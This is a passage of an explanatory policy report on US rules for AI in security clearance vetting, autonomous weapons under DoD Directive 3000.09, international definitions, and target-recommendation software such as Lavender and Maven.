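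Until the new policy appears, agencies rely on general law and their own internal rules, which vary considerably. The Defense Department has a 2021 memo with six tenets for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that GAO surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. The office that manages education on the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the tenets are only a memo and lack the status of a department instruction.

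The Department of Homeland Security's AI directive covers national security systems and the department's intelligence staff, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. Since September, the directive has used M-25-21's definition of high-impact AI, so the department applies this civilian label to national security systems, which the memo itself does not cover. The same revision narrowed the duty of human oversight. The January 2025 version required oversight whenever AI was used for a significant or final agency decision, but the new one requires it only for high-impact uses.

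The directive still forbids staff to rely solely on AI output for arrests, searches, civil penalties or refusals of benefits, unless the chief AI officer waives the rule. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told FedScoop that any competent officer could put together a justification for a waiver. The department's chief privacy officer, who used to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, now has the smaller task of ensuring that it complies with them.

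### From application to clearance

Soldiers, civil servants and contractors' employees can lose their jobs if they lack a security clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, carries out most US background investigations, and much of the process involves software.

An applicant first completes a long questionnaire about jobs, homes, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Automated checks then compare the answers with criminal, financial and other records. At this stage the software is used to collect information, not to make decisions. Investigators also conduct interviews for the most sensitive positions, or when a record raises a question.

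Some lower-level cases then go to electronic adjudication, in which a program tests the file against fixed rules. If the file passes, the program can grant the clearance without an adjudicator reading it. The program cannot refuse anyone, and a file that breaks a rule goes to a person. Medicare's WISeR trial has the same one-way design, but the risks differ. A mistaken clearance benefits the applicant and endangers government secrets. An applicant with a harmless irregularity waits longer, sometimes long enough to lose the job offer.

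Human adjudicators decide the remaining cases under 13 guidelines, covering subjects such as foreign influence, money, alcohol and criminal conduct. They are supposed to weigh the whole person, so an old debt that the applicant has since repaid need not be disqualifying. Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, adds that officials must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. This standard can magnify the influence of software, because an unexplained flag can itself be the doubt that leads to refusal. In a benefits case, by contrast, an official who cannot tell whether a flag is right may have to pay the claim.

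The government used to reinvestigate people with security clearances every five or ten years. For most of them, it has replaced this with continuous vetting, in which automated checks look for new arrests, debts and other events. Staff at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) check whether an alert is valid and worth pursuing before an investigator follows it up.

Reviewers need to check that each alert about a clearance holder concerns the right person. Suppose the software checks a million people each month and attaches someone else's record to one in 1,000. Another 500 people have a real arrest or debt that deserves attention. If the software flags them all, it raises 1,500 alerts, and two-thirds are about the wrong person. A reviewer can easily catch most of these mistakes by comparing dates of birth. Events the software misses are harder to catch because no alert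 prompts anyone to look.

If an adjudicator intends to refuse or revoke a clearance, the executive order requires the agency to explain its reasons in writing, as far as national security allows, and to supply the documents behind them on request, within the limits of freedom of information and privacy law. The person can hire a lawyer, reply in writing and appear in person at some stage. They can also appeal to a panel of at least three people, at least two of them from outside the security field. Employees of Pentagon contractors can instead have a hearing before an administrative judge. An agency head can withhold any of the order's procedures by certifying that following it would damage national security.

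These rights are stronger than most of what M-25-21 requires, and they apply whether or not software was involved. However, they do not cover suspensions, which the order does not treat as refusals or revocations. An employer or agency may suspend someone's access while it investigates an alert, and the person may be at home without pay for months before the rights to reasons and appeal begin.

The right to documents also depends on what the agency bases its decision on. If an adjudicator reads the bank records and cites only those, the agency can argue that a risk score was not part of its reasons and that it need not disclose the score. The 2024 framework required notice whenever AI had been "used to inform" an adverse decision, which would have included the score.

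### The limit on outside review

An employee who loses an appeal inside the agency has few further options because of the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. Thomas Egan worked at a US Navy submarine facility in Washington state where every job required a clearance. The Navy denied him one because of his criminal convictions, his failure to disclose two earlier convictions, and his past drinking problems, and then dismissed him. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissal.

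The court held, by five votes to three, that the board could not review whether the Navy was right to deny the clearance. Justice Blackmun reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that granting one requires predicting future behaviour, which expert agency officials are best placed to do. The board could still check that the job required a clearance, that the agency had denied it and that the dismissal followed the required procedure. The dissenters thought Congress had given employees like Egan a hearing on the merits. In another case that year, *Webster v. Doe*, the court allowed courts to hear claims that a security dismissal violated the Constitution.

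The reasoning in *Egan* applies somewhat less clearly to software. The court deferred to the judgment of trained people, and a program that matches records exercises no such judgment. If an adjudicator adopted a machine's risk score without further assessment, an employee could argue that nobody had made the expert prediction the court deferred to. A court might well reject this argument, reasoning that the agency showed its judgment by choosing the software. The employee would also need access to the file to prove what the adjudicator did, and an employee who did not know about the score could not make the argument.

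Employees have a more realistic chance of challenging a clearance decision on procedural grounds. In *Romero v. Department of Defense* (2008), a federal appeals court held that *Egan* does not stop the board from reviewing whether an agency followed its own rules when it revoked a clearance. An employee might therefore be able to enforce a binding agency regulation that required a named official to read the source records, even though the official's conclusion would remain beyond review. A presidential memo would probably not be enough, since NSPM-11, like the framework it replaced, disclaims any enforceable right.

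### Which definition covers AI in clearances

No public definition now clearly covers AI in clearance decisions across the government.

| Rule | Does it cover AI in a clearance decision? | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 framework (rescinded) | Yes, in a national security system, if the AI was a significant basis | Notice that AI informed an adverse decision; human consideration of a dispute |
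| NSPM-11 | It covers AI in national security agencies but has no category for decisions about individuals | Accountable commanders and agency heads |
| M-25-21 | Only outside national security systems, if the output is a principal basis | Human review and appeal, "when appropriate" |
| Homeland Security directive | Yes, within that department, if the output is a principal basis | Human oversight, which the chief AI officer can waive |
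| Executive Order 12968 | It has no test for technology | Reasons, documents, reply and appeal |

M-25-21 is the policy most likely to cover a vetting system that holds only unclassified information, and the statute's exception for personnel management suggests that such a system need not be a national security system. An agency could argue that the system is critical to intelligence work or that it involves intelligence activities. The exception does not apply to systems that involve intelligence activities.

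Even if M-25-21 applies to the system, its other tests exclude most of the current process. Electronic adjudication is the one step where software decides alone, but it applies rules that people wrote, so it is not AI under the memo. Record checks that look for a new arrest or an unpaid debt are mostly not AI for the same reason. A model that learned from past cases which alerts deserve attention would be AI. But if an adjudicator then read the records and wrote an independent justification, the agency could use Kupor's reasoning to conclude that the model's output was not a principal basis for the decision. The employee would learn that a model had selected the alert only if the agency chose to say so.

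## Autonomous weapons

M-25-21, the civilian AI memo, does not cover weapons, which count as national security systems. The Pentagon has its own rule for them, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which revised a 2012 policy. The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does, not by whether they contain AI, so a weapon that runs simple handwritten software can count as autonomous. According to Just Security, Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radar in the early 1990s, is arguably autonomous under this definition.

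### Who selects the target

An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning that a person can intervene and end the attack before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

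A semi-autonomous weapon may search for, track and identify targets, rank those the operator has selected, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target, provided that the operator decides what it attacks. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal. They were still semi-autonomous under the US definitions because operators picked the final targets on their screens.

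The directive defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets. A commander who orders a drone to destroy any enemy tank in a valley has chosen a place and a type of target, but the drone selects the individual tanks, so it is autonomous.

The definitions also use different criteria. An autonomous weapon is one that can select targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one that someone intends to use only on selected targets. A drone that could strike without an operator's approval, but whose unit always has an operator approve each strike, fits both definitions. Whether it needs senior approval depends on its intended use. According to Just Security, some weapons that could operate fully autonomously are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, and Anduril's Altius drone appears to be one of them.

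An armed force could therefore turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one just by changing the orders for its use. The directive forbids commanders to use a weapon outside its exempt category without specific approval. Outsiders have more difficulty telling whether a force has used a weapon autonomously. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, and some analysts concluded that the drone had attacked retreating fighters by itself. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

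### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to:

- autonomous or semi-autonomous cyber capabilities;
- unarmed platforms;
- unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator guides manually;
- mines and unexploded ordnance;
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

Some of these exclusions are easy to justify. An unguided bomb does not select a target, and a soldier controls where a wire-guided missile goes. Mines do attack whoever sets them off, with no operator involved, but separate rules cover them.

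The exclusion for cyber capabilities is harder to defend, because the directive covers non-lethal and non-physical force from weapon systems but would exempt a program that spread through an enemy's networks and chose which power stations to disable. An official told DefenseScoop that the 2012 version also excluded cyber systems and that other policies govern them (*Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

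The exclusion for systems that are not weapons matters more as software takes over the coordination of many drones. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials still apply the definition mainly to individual drones and missiles, although the software that commands a group of them may soon choose the targets. It proposes that the definition cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or directs one. The current wording may already cover such agents, since it doesn't require the selection to happen on board the munition. The paper also describes its proposal as covering any military agent whose actions "can lead to a kill", which is far broader and would include software that only recommends targets.

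The directive binds only the Defense Department, as Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*. It would not apply to an armed drone operated by the CIA.

### Senior review and its exemptions

Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, which means putting them into operational use.

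| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations of the weapon, its training and its doctrine show that it allows them |
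| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that the department can quickly reprogram it |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

At the first stage, the officials must also verify that the weapon can finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will otherwise stop or request an operator's input. They check that the design and the planned tactics account for risks to people and things that are not targets.

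Four kinds of weapon need no senior review. The examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the directive.

| Exempt weapon | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | No mode in which anyone intends it to work autonomously | A missile that follows the truck its operator chose |
| Operator-supervised defence of bases, or of vehicles and ships with people aboard | Only against equipment, and only to stop urgent or massed attacks | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles |
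| Operator-supervised defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Only against equipment | A gun that protects a robot boat |
| Autonomous, with non-lethal and non-physical effects | Only against equipment | A jammer that disables small drones |

Missile defence is the clearest case for an exemption. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that such systems are broadly accepted and that dozens of armed forces already use them. But the exemption for uncrewed vessels is looser than the one for crewed ships because it does not require an urgent or massed attack. Under the directive's wording, a robot boat with a distant supervisor could fire on a crewed patrol boat to protect itself, even if no senior official had reviewed the weapon.

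The military service that wants the weapon makes the first judgment about whether an exemption applies, much as civilian agencies do with the high-impact label. It should document that judgment before development and again before fielding. A working group of Pentagon officials advises the service on request.

A service must also seek a new review if it changes an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, environments or targets so much that the weapon falls outside the earlier approval. The comparison is with the approved version, so small software updates can add up to a change that needs review. Someone has to track the cumulative change, though, and the directive sets no threshold for it.

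The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive sets no time limit on this waiver, whereas a chief AI officer must recertify a civilian waiver every year. The 2026 defence authorisation act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Until the end of 2029, the Pentagon must also send Congress an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

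In *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), DefenseScoop reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the Defense Department's review. The department can reasonably keep a weapon's capabilities secret, but it could publish the number of reviews, refusals and waivers without revealing those capabilities.

### Judgment without approval of each strike

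The directive's best-known requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed so that the people in charge can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, says that human judgment in US policy on autonomous weapons means broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. The service also says that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a common claim in the press.

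Pentagon statements have added to the confusion. In the NOTUS article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. This does not match the directive, which defines weapons that work without an operator's further intervention and sets out how officials can approve them. The statement may still describe what the armed forces do. Just Security found no reports that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, though it also found no direct denial.

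Current practice could change. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, states that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

Suppose a commander releases an autonomous weapon for one hour over a stretch of sea with no civilian shipping and sets it to attack a particular class of warship. The commander has exercised judgment about the place, the time and the kind of target, though no person sees the ship that the weapon sinks. This could meet the standard if the weapon passed its reviews and the crew had the required training.

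Human review of autonomous weapons differs from review in benefits or hiring because most of it happens before anyone knows which target the weapon will find. Senior officials review the weapon, and the commander reviews the plan for using it.

### The tanks that scatter

A "specific target group" is a discrete group of potential targets, and the directive's example is a particular formation of enemy tanks. A general class of targets or a type, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. Just Security tests this wording with the case of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to hide.

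Some invented figures illustrate the difficulty. The formation had ten tanks, and the brigade sends ten drones. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank can travel ten kilometres in 20 minutes, so the ten could be anywhere in an area of about 314 square kilometres. Five tanks of the same model from another enemy unit are also in that area. If the drones recognise only the model and each attacks a different tank at random, about three of their ten targets will be tanks that no operator selected.

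Those three strikes may be lawful, since enemy tanks are normally legitimate targets. But under the directive, the question is whether the operator or the drones selected the targets. That depends on what makes a group still count as one group after its members separate.

| What the "group" means | A swarm that hunts for the scattered tanks | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| These ten vehicles, wherever they go | Semi-autonomous, if the drones can tell the ten from other tanks | Not required |
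| The formation, for as long as it stays together | Autonomous, because the selected group no longer exists | Required |
| Any enemy tank in the search area | Autonomous, because a type of target is not a group | Required |

The directive's text rules out calling the swarm semi-autonomous under the last meaning, but either of the other two is a fair reading. A service that wanted to avoid the senior review would choose the first. It would then have to show that its drones could recognise ten particular tanks after 20 minutes out of sight. If they could not, the swarm would in practice be attacking a type of target.

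The service could also argue from the directive's treatment of "fire and forget" missiles. These may find their targets only after launch, but they still count as semi-autonomous if the tactics maximise the probability that the selected targets are the only ones the seeker can detect. A tank at the same speed moves 250 metres in 30 seconds, so a crew that aims well can be fairly confident of this. After 20 minutes the tank could be anywhere within 314 square kilometres, and no tactic gives similar confidence over that area. But the directive sets no maximum time between selection and attack, so it is unclear at what point between 30 seconds and 20 minutes the argument fails.

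The service has to settle these questions long before any battle, because the need for review depends on how it intends to use the swarm. If it wants a mode in which the drones keep searching after a formation breaks up, it has to decide whether that mode is autonomous. A single autonomous mode is enough to require senior review of the whole weapon. The service could instead program the drones to return or ask the operator when the formation breaks up. The swarm would then be semi-autonomous under any interpretation, but the enemy could defeat it by scattering and jamming the radio link.

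The directive's general design rules apply whichever label the service chooses. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get further operator input. These rules protect against a swarm that strays beyond its orders, but not against very broad orders. Just Security adds that it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the drones broke the law of war while hunting for individual tanks.

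### The update due in September 2026

In NSPM-11, President Trump gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published an update, and there was no sign of press coverage of one, so the 2023 version seems to be current. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have changed the directive without releasing the new text. By law the secretary must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain it, so some members of Congress could know more than the public.

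The Pentagon is meanwhile preparing a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems. A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The White House memorandum calls in general terms for an update that ensures the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The secretary must review the directive every year after that. The president gave no instruction to keep, tighten or drop the senior review, the exemptions or the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

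Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to the defense secretary to ask what the department was considering. He told NOTUS that taking people out of these decisions makes it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, is less worried about the update because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. That is a good reason to expect careful testing but a weaker reason to expect tight limits on target selection, since a weapon can reliably attack every tank in an area.

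The 2023 revision of the US policy on autonomous weapons is some guide to how much another update might change. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the revision was meant to make these weapons easier to bring into service. Human Rights Watch, in *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), found that it did not radically alter the 2012 policy, and considered the approach in both versions an inadequate response to the dangers.

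### The Senate committee's draft

Congress may put parts of the directive into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the defence authorisation act for 2027, the annual law that sets military policy. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added specific requirements. Autonomous weapons would have to:

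- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include a way to intervene in an attack or end it;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target.

The draft would also write the existing review process into law and set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would require that commanders be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force.

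The records could help most in a case like that of the tanks. If each drone stored what it saw and why it attacked, an investigator could find out whether it had recognised one of the ten selected tanks or only that its target was a tank. The present directive requires that the relevant personnel be able to audit a weapon's data sources, but it does not explicitly require a log of each target selection.

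NOTUS notes that the draft does not explain what human judgment would involve. The list makes the phrase more concrete, but it only covers what the machine must allow a person to do. A weapon could have a well-designed override button, for example, while its supervisor watches 50 drones at once and never uses it.

Congress could make such a rule stricter or looser. A bill from the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would have the secretary sort autonomous weapons and military AI by the level of human judgment they need to limit danger to personnel and civilians. This would at least define "appropriate" through written levels that Congress could examine. Another Senate bill, S.4682 (U.S. Congress), would require supervision and a means of intervention only "to the maximum extent practicable" and where appropriate to the system's design. Under that wording, a military service could argue that drones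 built to fly without a radio link need no supervisor.

The committee's draft is more definite about nuclear weapons. It prohibits using autonomous technology or AI for any decision to start the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon. The rescinded 2024 framework had a similar rule. The ban does not cover choosing targets for nuclear weapons, though Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed that extension in a separate bill, so an AI system could still help draw up the list of targets from which a president chooses.

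The committee's draft had not become law by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The full Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debate on 14 July, short of the 60 votes needed. The House passed its own version 216 to 212 on 22 July. Liang describes the House text on autonomous weapons as shorter and more deferential, since it mainly directs the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind.

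After the Thanksgiving break, the leaders of the two armed services committees were still working on a compromise, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. If Congress does not pass it before 3 January 2027, both bills lapse and a Democratic majority starts over on new ones. The provisions might survive even then, because much of the Senate wording comes from a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee.

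### Definitions in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. In 2017 they moved the work to a formal group of experts. The group decides by consensus, so one government can block a text, and the group has never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons.

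Proposed definitions of autonomous weapons differ mainly in how much human involvement excludes a weapon. The chair's 2025 working text describes a combination of weapons and technology that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross includes any weapon that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention, typically because its sensors match something to a general profile, and regards mines as a rudimentary example. China's 2018 proposal is much narrower, covering only weapons that operate without human control throughout the task, that people cannot stop, and that learn and extend their abilities by themselves.

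| Definition | Supervised ship's gun against missiles | Swarm that hunts for scattered tanks by their type |
|---|---|---|
| US directive | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review | Autonomous, unless the original formation still counts as the selected group |
| Chair's working text, 2025 | Covered | Covered |
| Red Cross | Covered | Covered |
| China, 2018 | Not covered, because people can stop it | Not covered if an operator can recall it |

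A government that opposed all restrictions could accept a treaty with the Chinese definition, because hardly any weapon would meet it. The Red Cross definition covers weapons that armed forces have used for decades, so a treaty based on it could not simply ban every weapon that meets it. The Red Cross proposes to ban only some of these weapons, including those that target people, and to regulate the rest.

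Governments have so far agreed mainly on nonbinding statements. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed a US-led political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban on autonomous weapons, which the US government does not support. In 2023 the UN set a goal of concluding a binding treaty by 2026.

That goal was still unmet in July 2026, partly because governments disagree about how to define these weapons, according to Just Security. Countries developing them have also consistently resisted calls for a binding treaty, as Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic complained after the 2023 directive came out.

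### Flexible judgment or meaningful control

The disagreement over definitions is partly about the role humans should play. The United States wants "appropriate levels of human judgment", while many governments and campaigners want "meaningful human control". Close allies use other phrases, and The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, lists three among Australia's coalition partners.

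A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, argues that because weapons vary, no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every context. Suppose a ship detects ten missiles 20 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second. The crew has about 67 seconds to respond. An officer who takes ten seconds to approve each shot can authorise only six before the missiles hit, so a rule requiring approval for each shot would lead to deaths without protecting anyone.

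Supporters of the US standard can add that control does not guarantee judgment, since an operator may approve every target without thinking. A commander who spends a day planning where and when to release an autonomous weapon may contribute much more to the decision.

According to a second US paper from 2018, automated identification and targeting can let weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. This is plausible for some weapons but hard to check, because the Pentagon publishes no results from its reviews. Another argument for autonomous weapons is military competition. *Defining Autonomy* identifies Russia's V2U drone as the closest to full autonomy, and a drone that needs no radio link is hard to jam.

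The case for meaningful human control rests on the law of war and on responsibility. An attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Both judgments depend on the facts at the time. When the brigade launches its swarm, the tanks are in an open field. Twenty minutes later, one is behind a clinic. The commander's judgment about attacking in the field doesn't cover an attack beside the clinic, and unless the drone can make a new judgment, nobody does. Gillibrand made the moral argument that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm."

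"Meaningful human control" has no agreed meaning either, as Just Security points out. If it requires a person to approve every strike, it would prohibit the missile defences that dozens of armed forces use. If it only requires a person to choose the type of target, the area and the time, it is close to what a careful commander already does under the US directive.

In practice, the US standard and meaningful human control differ on whether there is a minimum level of human judgment. Under the US standard, which the United States has deliberately left vague, officials can conclude that the appropriate level of judgment after launch is none. Supporters of meaningful human control want a minimum for every mission, although they disagree on what it should be. For weapons that attack on land, it could be a limit on the time between a person's last look at the target area and the attack, rather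 than a requirement to approve each strike. With a limit of two minutes, ordinary fire-and-forget missiles would still be legal, but a swarm would need human approval before searching for tanks.

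## Software that recommends targets

Most definitions of autonomous weapons leave out software that searches intelligence for possible targets and recommends them to an officer, because the officer selects the targets and a separate weapon attacks them. Military writers call such software a decision support system. Autonomous weapons still dominate the discussion among scholars and governments, according to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), which counts decision support among AI's other military uses.

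Under the US directive, an operator who accepts the software's proposal has selected the target, however little the operator checked. The directive has no reliance test like those in the civilian rules. An officer who approves a recommendation every 20 seconds could select 180 targets in an hour without the software needing senior review, while a drone that finds and destroys a single radar by itself would normally need that review.

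Calling the software a weapon would not solve the problem, because a definition that covered everything contributing to a strike would include maps, radios and spreadsheets, and might even include people. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that if an armed force is a system made of interacting systems, an individual soldier could count as an autonomous weapon system.

### One target from sensor to strike

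In an invented example, a US command suspects that a warehouse near a port holds anti-ship missiles. The table simplifies the sequence of steps. The staff involved have traditionally included analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

| Step | What people do | Where AI can enter | Main rules |
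|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Collect satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals | It marks trucks and launchers in the images | Intelligence law and the Pentagon's AI tenets |
| Development | Record what the building is and who uses it | It merges sources and points out conflicts | The duty to distinguish military targets from civilian ones |
| Nomination | Propose the warehouse and rank it against other targets | It produces and ranks the list | Targeting doctrine |
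| Checks | Review the law and estimate civilian harm | It estimates how many people are nearby | Proportionality and precautions |
| Approval | A commander accepts or rejects the target | It supplies a rank or a confidence score | Rules of engagement and command responsibility |
| Strike | A crew launches a missile | It guides the missile | Directive 3000.09 and the legal review of weapons |

The autonomous weapons directive applies only to the last step of an attack, and a missile that flies to coordinates a commander approved needs no senior review. The law of war covers the whole attack. Besides distinction and proportionality (the rule against excessive civilian harm), it requires feasible precautions before each attack, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes. These duties don't depend on a definition of AI, so an army cannot avoid them by calling its software a database. But they don't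 specify how an officer should test a recommendation or how long the test should take.

When President Trump rescinded the 2024 national security framework, he also removed the most specific US rule on AI in these checks, which had restricted AI estimates of civilian casualties.

Several checks can fail together because they use the same information. Suppose a warehouse became a clinic three years ago, but the database still lists it as a missile store. The software ranks it highly because it is near a port. A lawyer approves an attack on a missile store, and a specialist who estimates civilian harm expects an empty building at night. The commander then sees a target that has passed every check, although nobody has looked at a recent photograph.

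The Cove describes a commander with 90 seconds to decide on a recommendation to which the software gave a confidence score of 0.94. Staff from an allied force had built the case over 16 hours, the commander had met none of them, and the legal officer had 30 seconds to advise. The commander could not tell from the score whether the underlying data were current, unless someone had designed it to reflect that.

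The Pentagon's purchasing rules do little to ensure that the commander's review is workable. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applied the department's software purchasing process to a hypothetical programme called "Targeting AI". It found extensive general guidance on responsible AI, but no fixed mechanism to verify, before the programme leaves its planning phase, that the design allows meaningful human oversight.

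### Lavender

The best-known claims about such software concern the Israeli army's Lavender system in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) draws on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. According to them, Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks, and the army treated its output "as if it were a human decision". One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was male. The officers knew that the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

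According to *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024), Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants from sources such as photographs, phone data and social media connections, and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Its training data reportedly included some civil defence workers. Another system, Gospel, helped produce targets such as buildings (IEMed, 2025). A third, "Where's Daddy?", tracked marked people and showed when they had entered their family homes.

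The 10% figure probably means that 10% of the people marked were not militants, or about 3,700 of the 37,000. A 10% error rate across Gaza's roughly two million residents would have produced about 200,000 wrong names, far more than the whole list. Checking that a target is male does not reveal whether the software mistook him for a militant.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the checks would take about 6,200 hours, or six weeks for 26 officers working 40 hours a week. Ten minutes might still be too short for a decision to kill someone, and trained officers may have been scarce. Even so, a large army could probably have spent much longer on each name than Abraham's sources described.

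The army denied using any AI system "that identifies terrorist operatives" or predicts whether a person is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources to aid human analysis, and called the published figures baseless. An Israeli intelligence official told the Washington Post that an officer must sign off on any recommendation, according to NZ Herald. That requirement is compatible with Abraham's account, because an approval that takes 20 seconds would still meet it. But the army's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a militant conflicts with the reported score from 1 to 100, and outsiders have no access to the records that could settle the matter.

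Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli army used in Gaza and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This criticism, which does not depend on the six officers, supports the concern about accuracy but doesn't confirm the approval times.

People also made decisions that the software did not. Abraham's sources reported that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. They also said the definition of a Hamas operative changed, which Emelie Andersin discusses in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*. A looser definition makes more people count as correct targets, even if the model stays the same. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch says that how armies use these systems comes down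 to "human decisions".

If the officers' account is right, Lavender would meet almost any civilian test of reliance on AI, since Kupor's hiring memo treats officials merely ratifying AI output as grounds for the high-impact label. Even if the US weapons directive applied to Israel, it would not cover the software, which is not a weapon, or the unguided bombs that the army reportedly dropped on many of these targets.

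### Maven in the Iran war

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find possible militant hideouts in drone footage. Palantir developed it into the Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs and gained Anthropic's Claude model in late 2024. Commanders can use the combined system to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. By September 2026 the Defense Department had made Maven central to its operations.

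US and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 in the first month. The first day's total averages one target about every 86 seconds, but this doesn't measure review time per target, because staff had prepared lists beforehand and many people worked in parallel. People involved in a Pentagon inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that work on proposed target lists took staff several minutes with Maven, compared with hours in past conflicts.

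By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. The war was still going on in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory, and that operators had very little time to check whether targets were legitimate.

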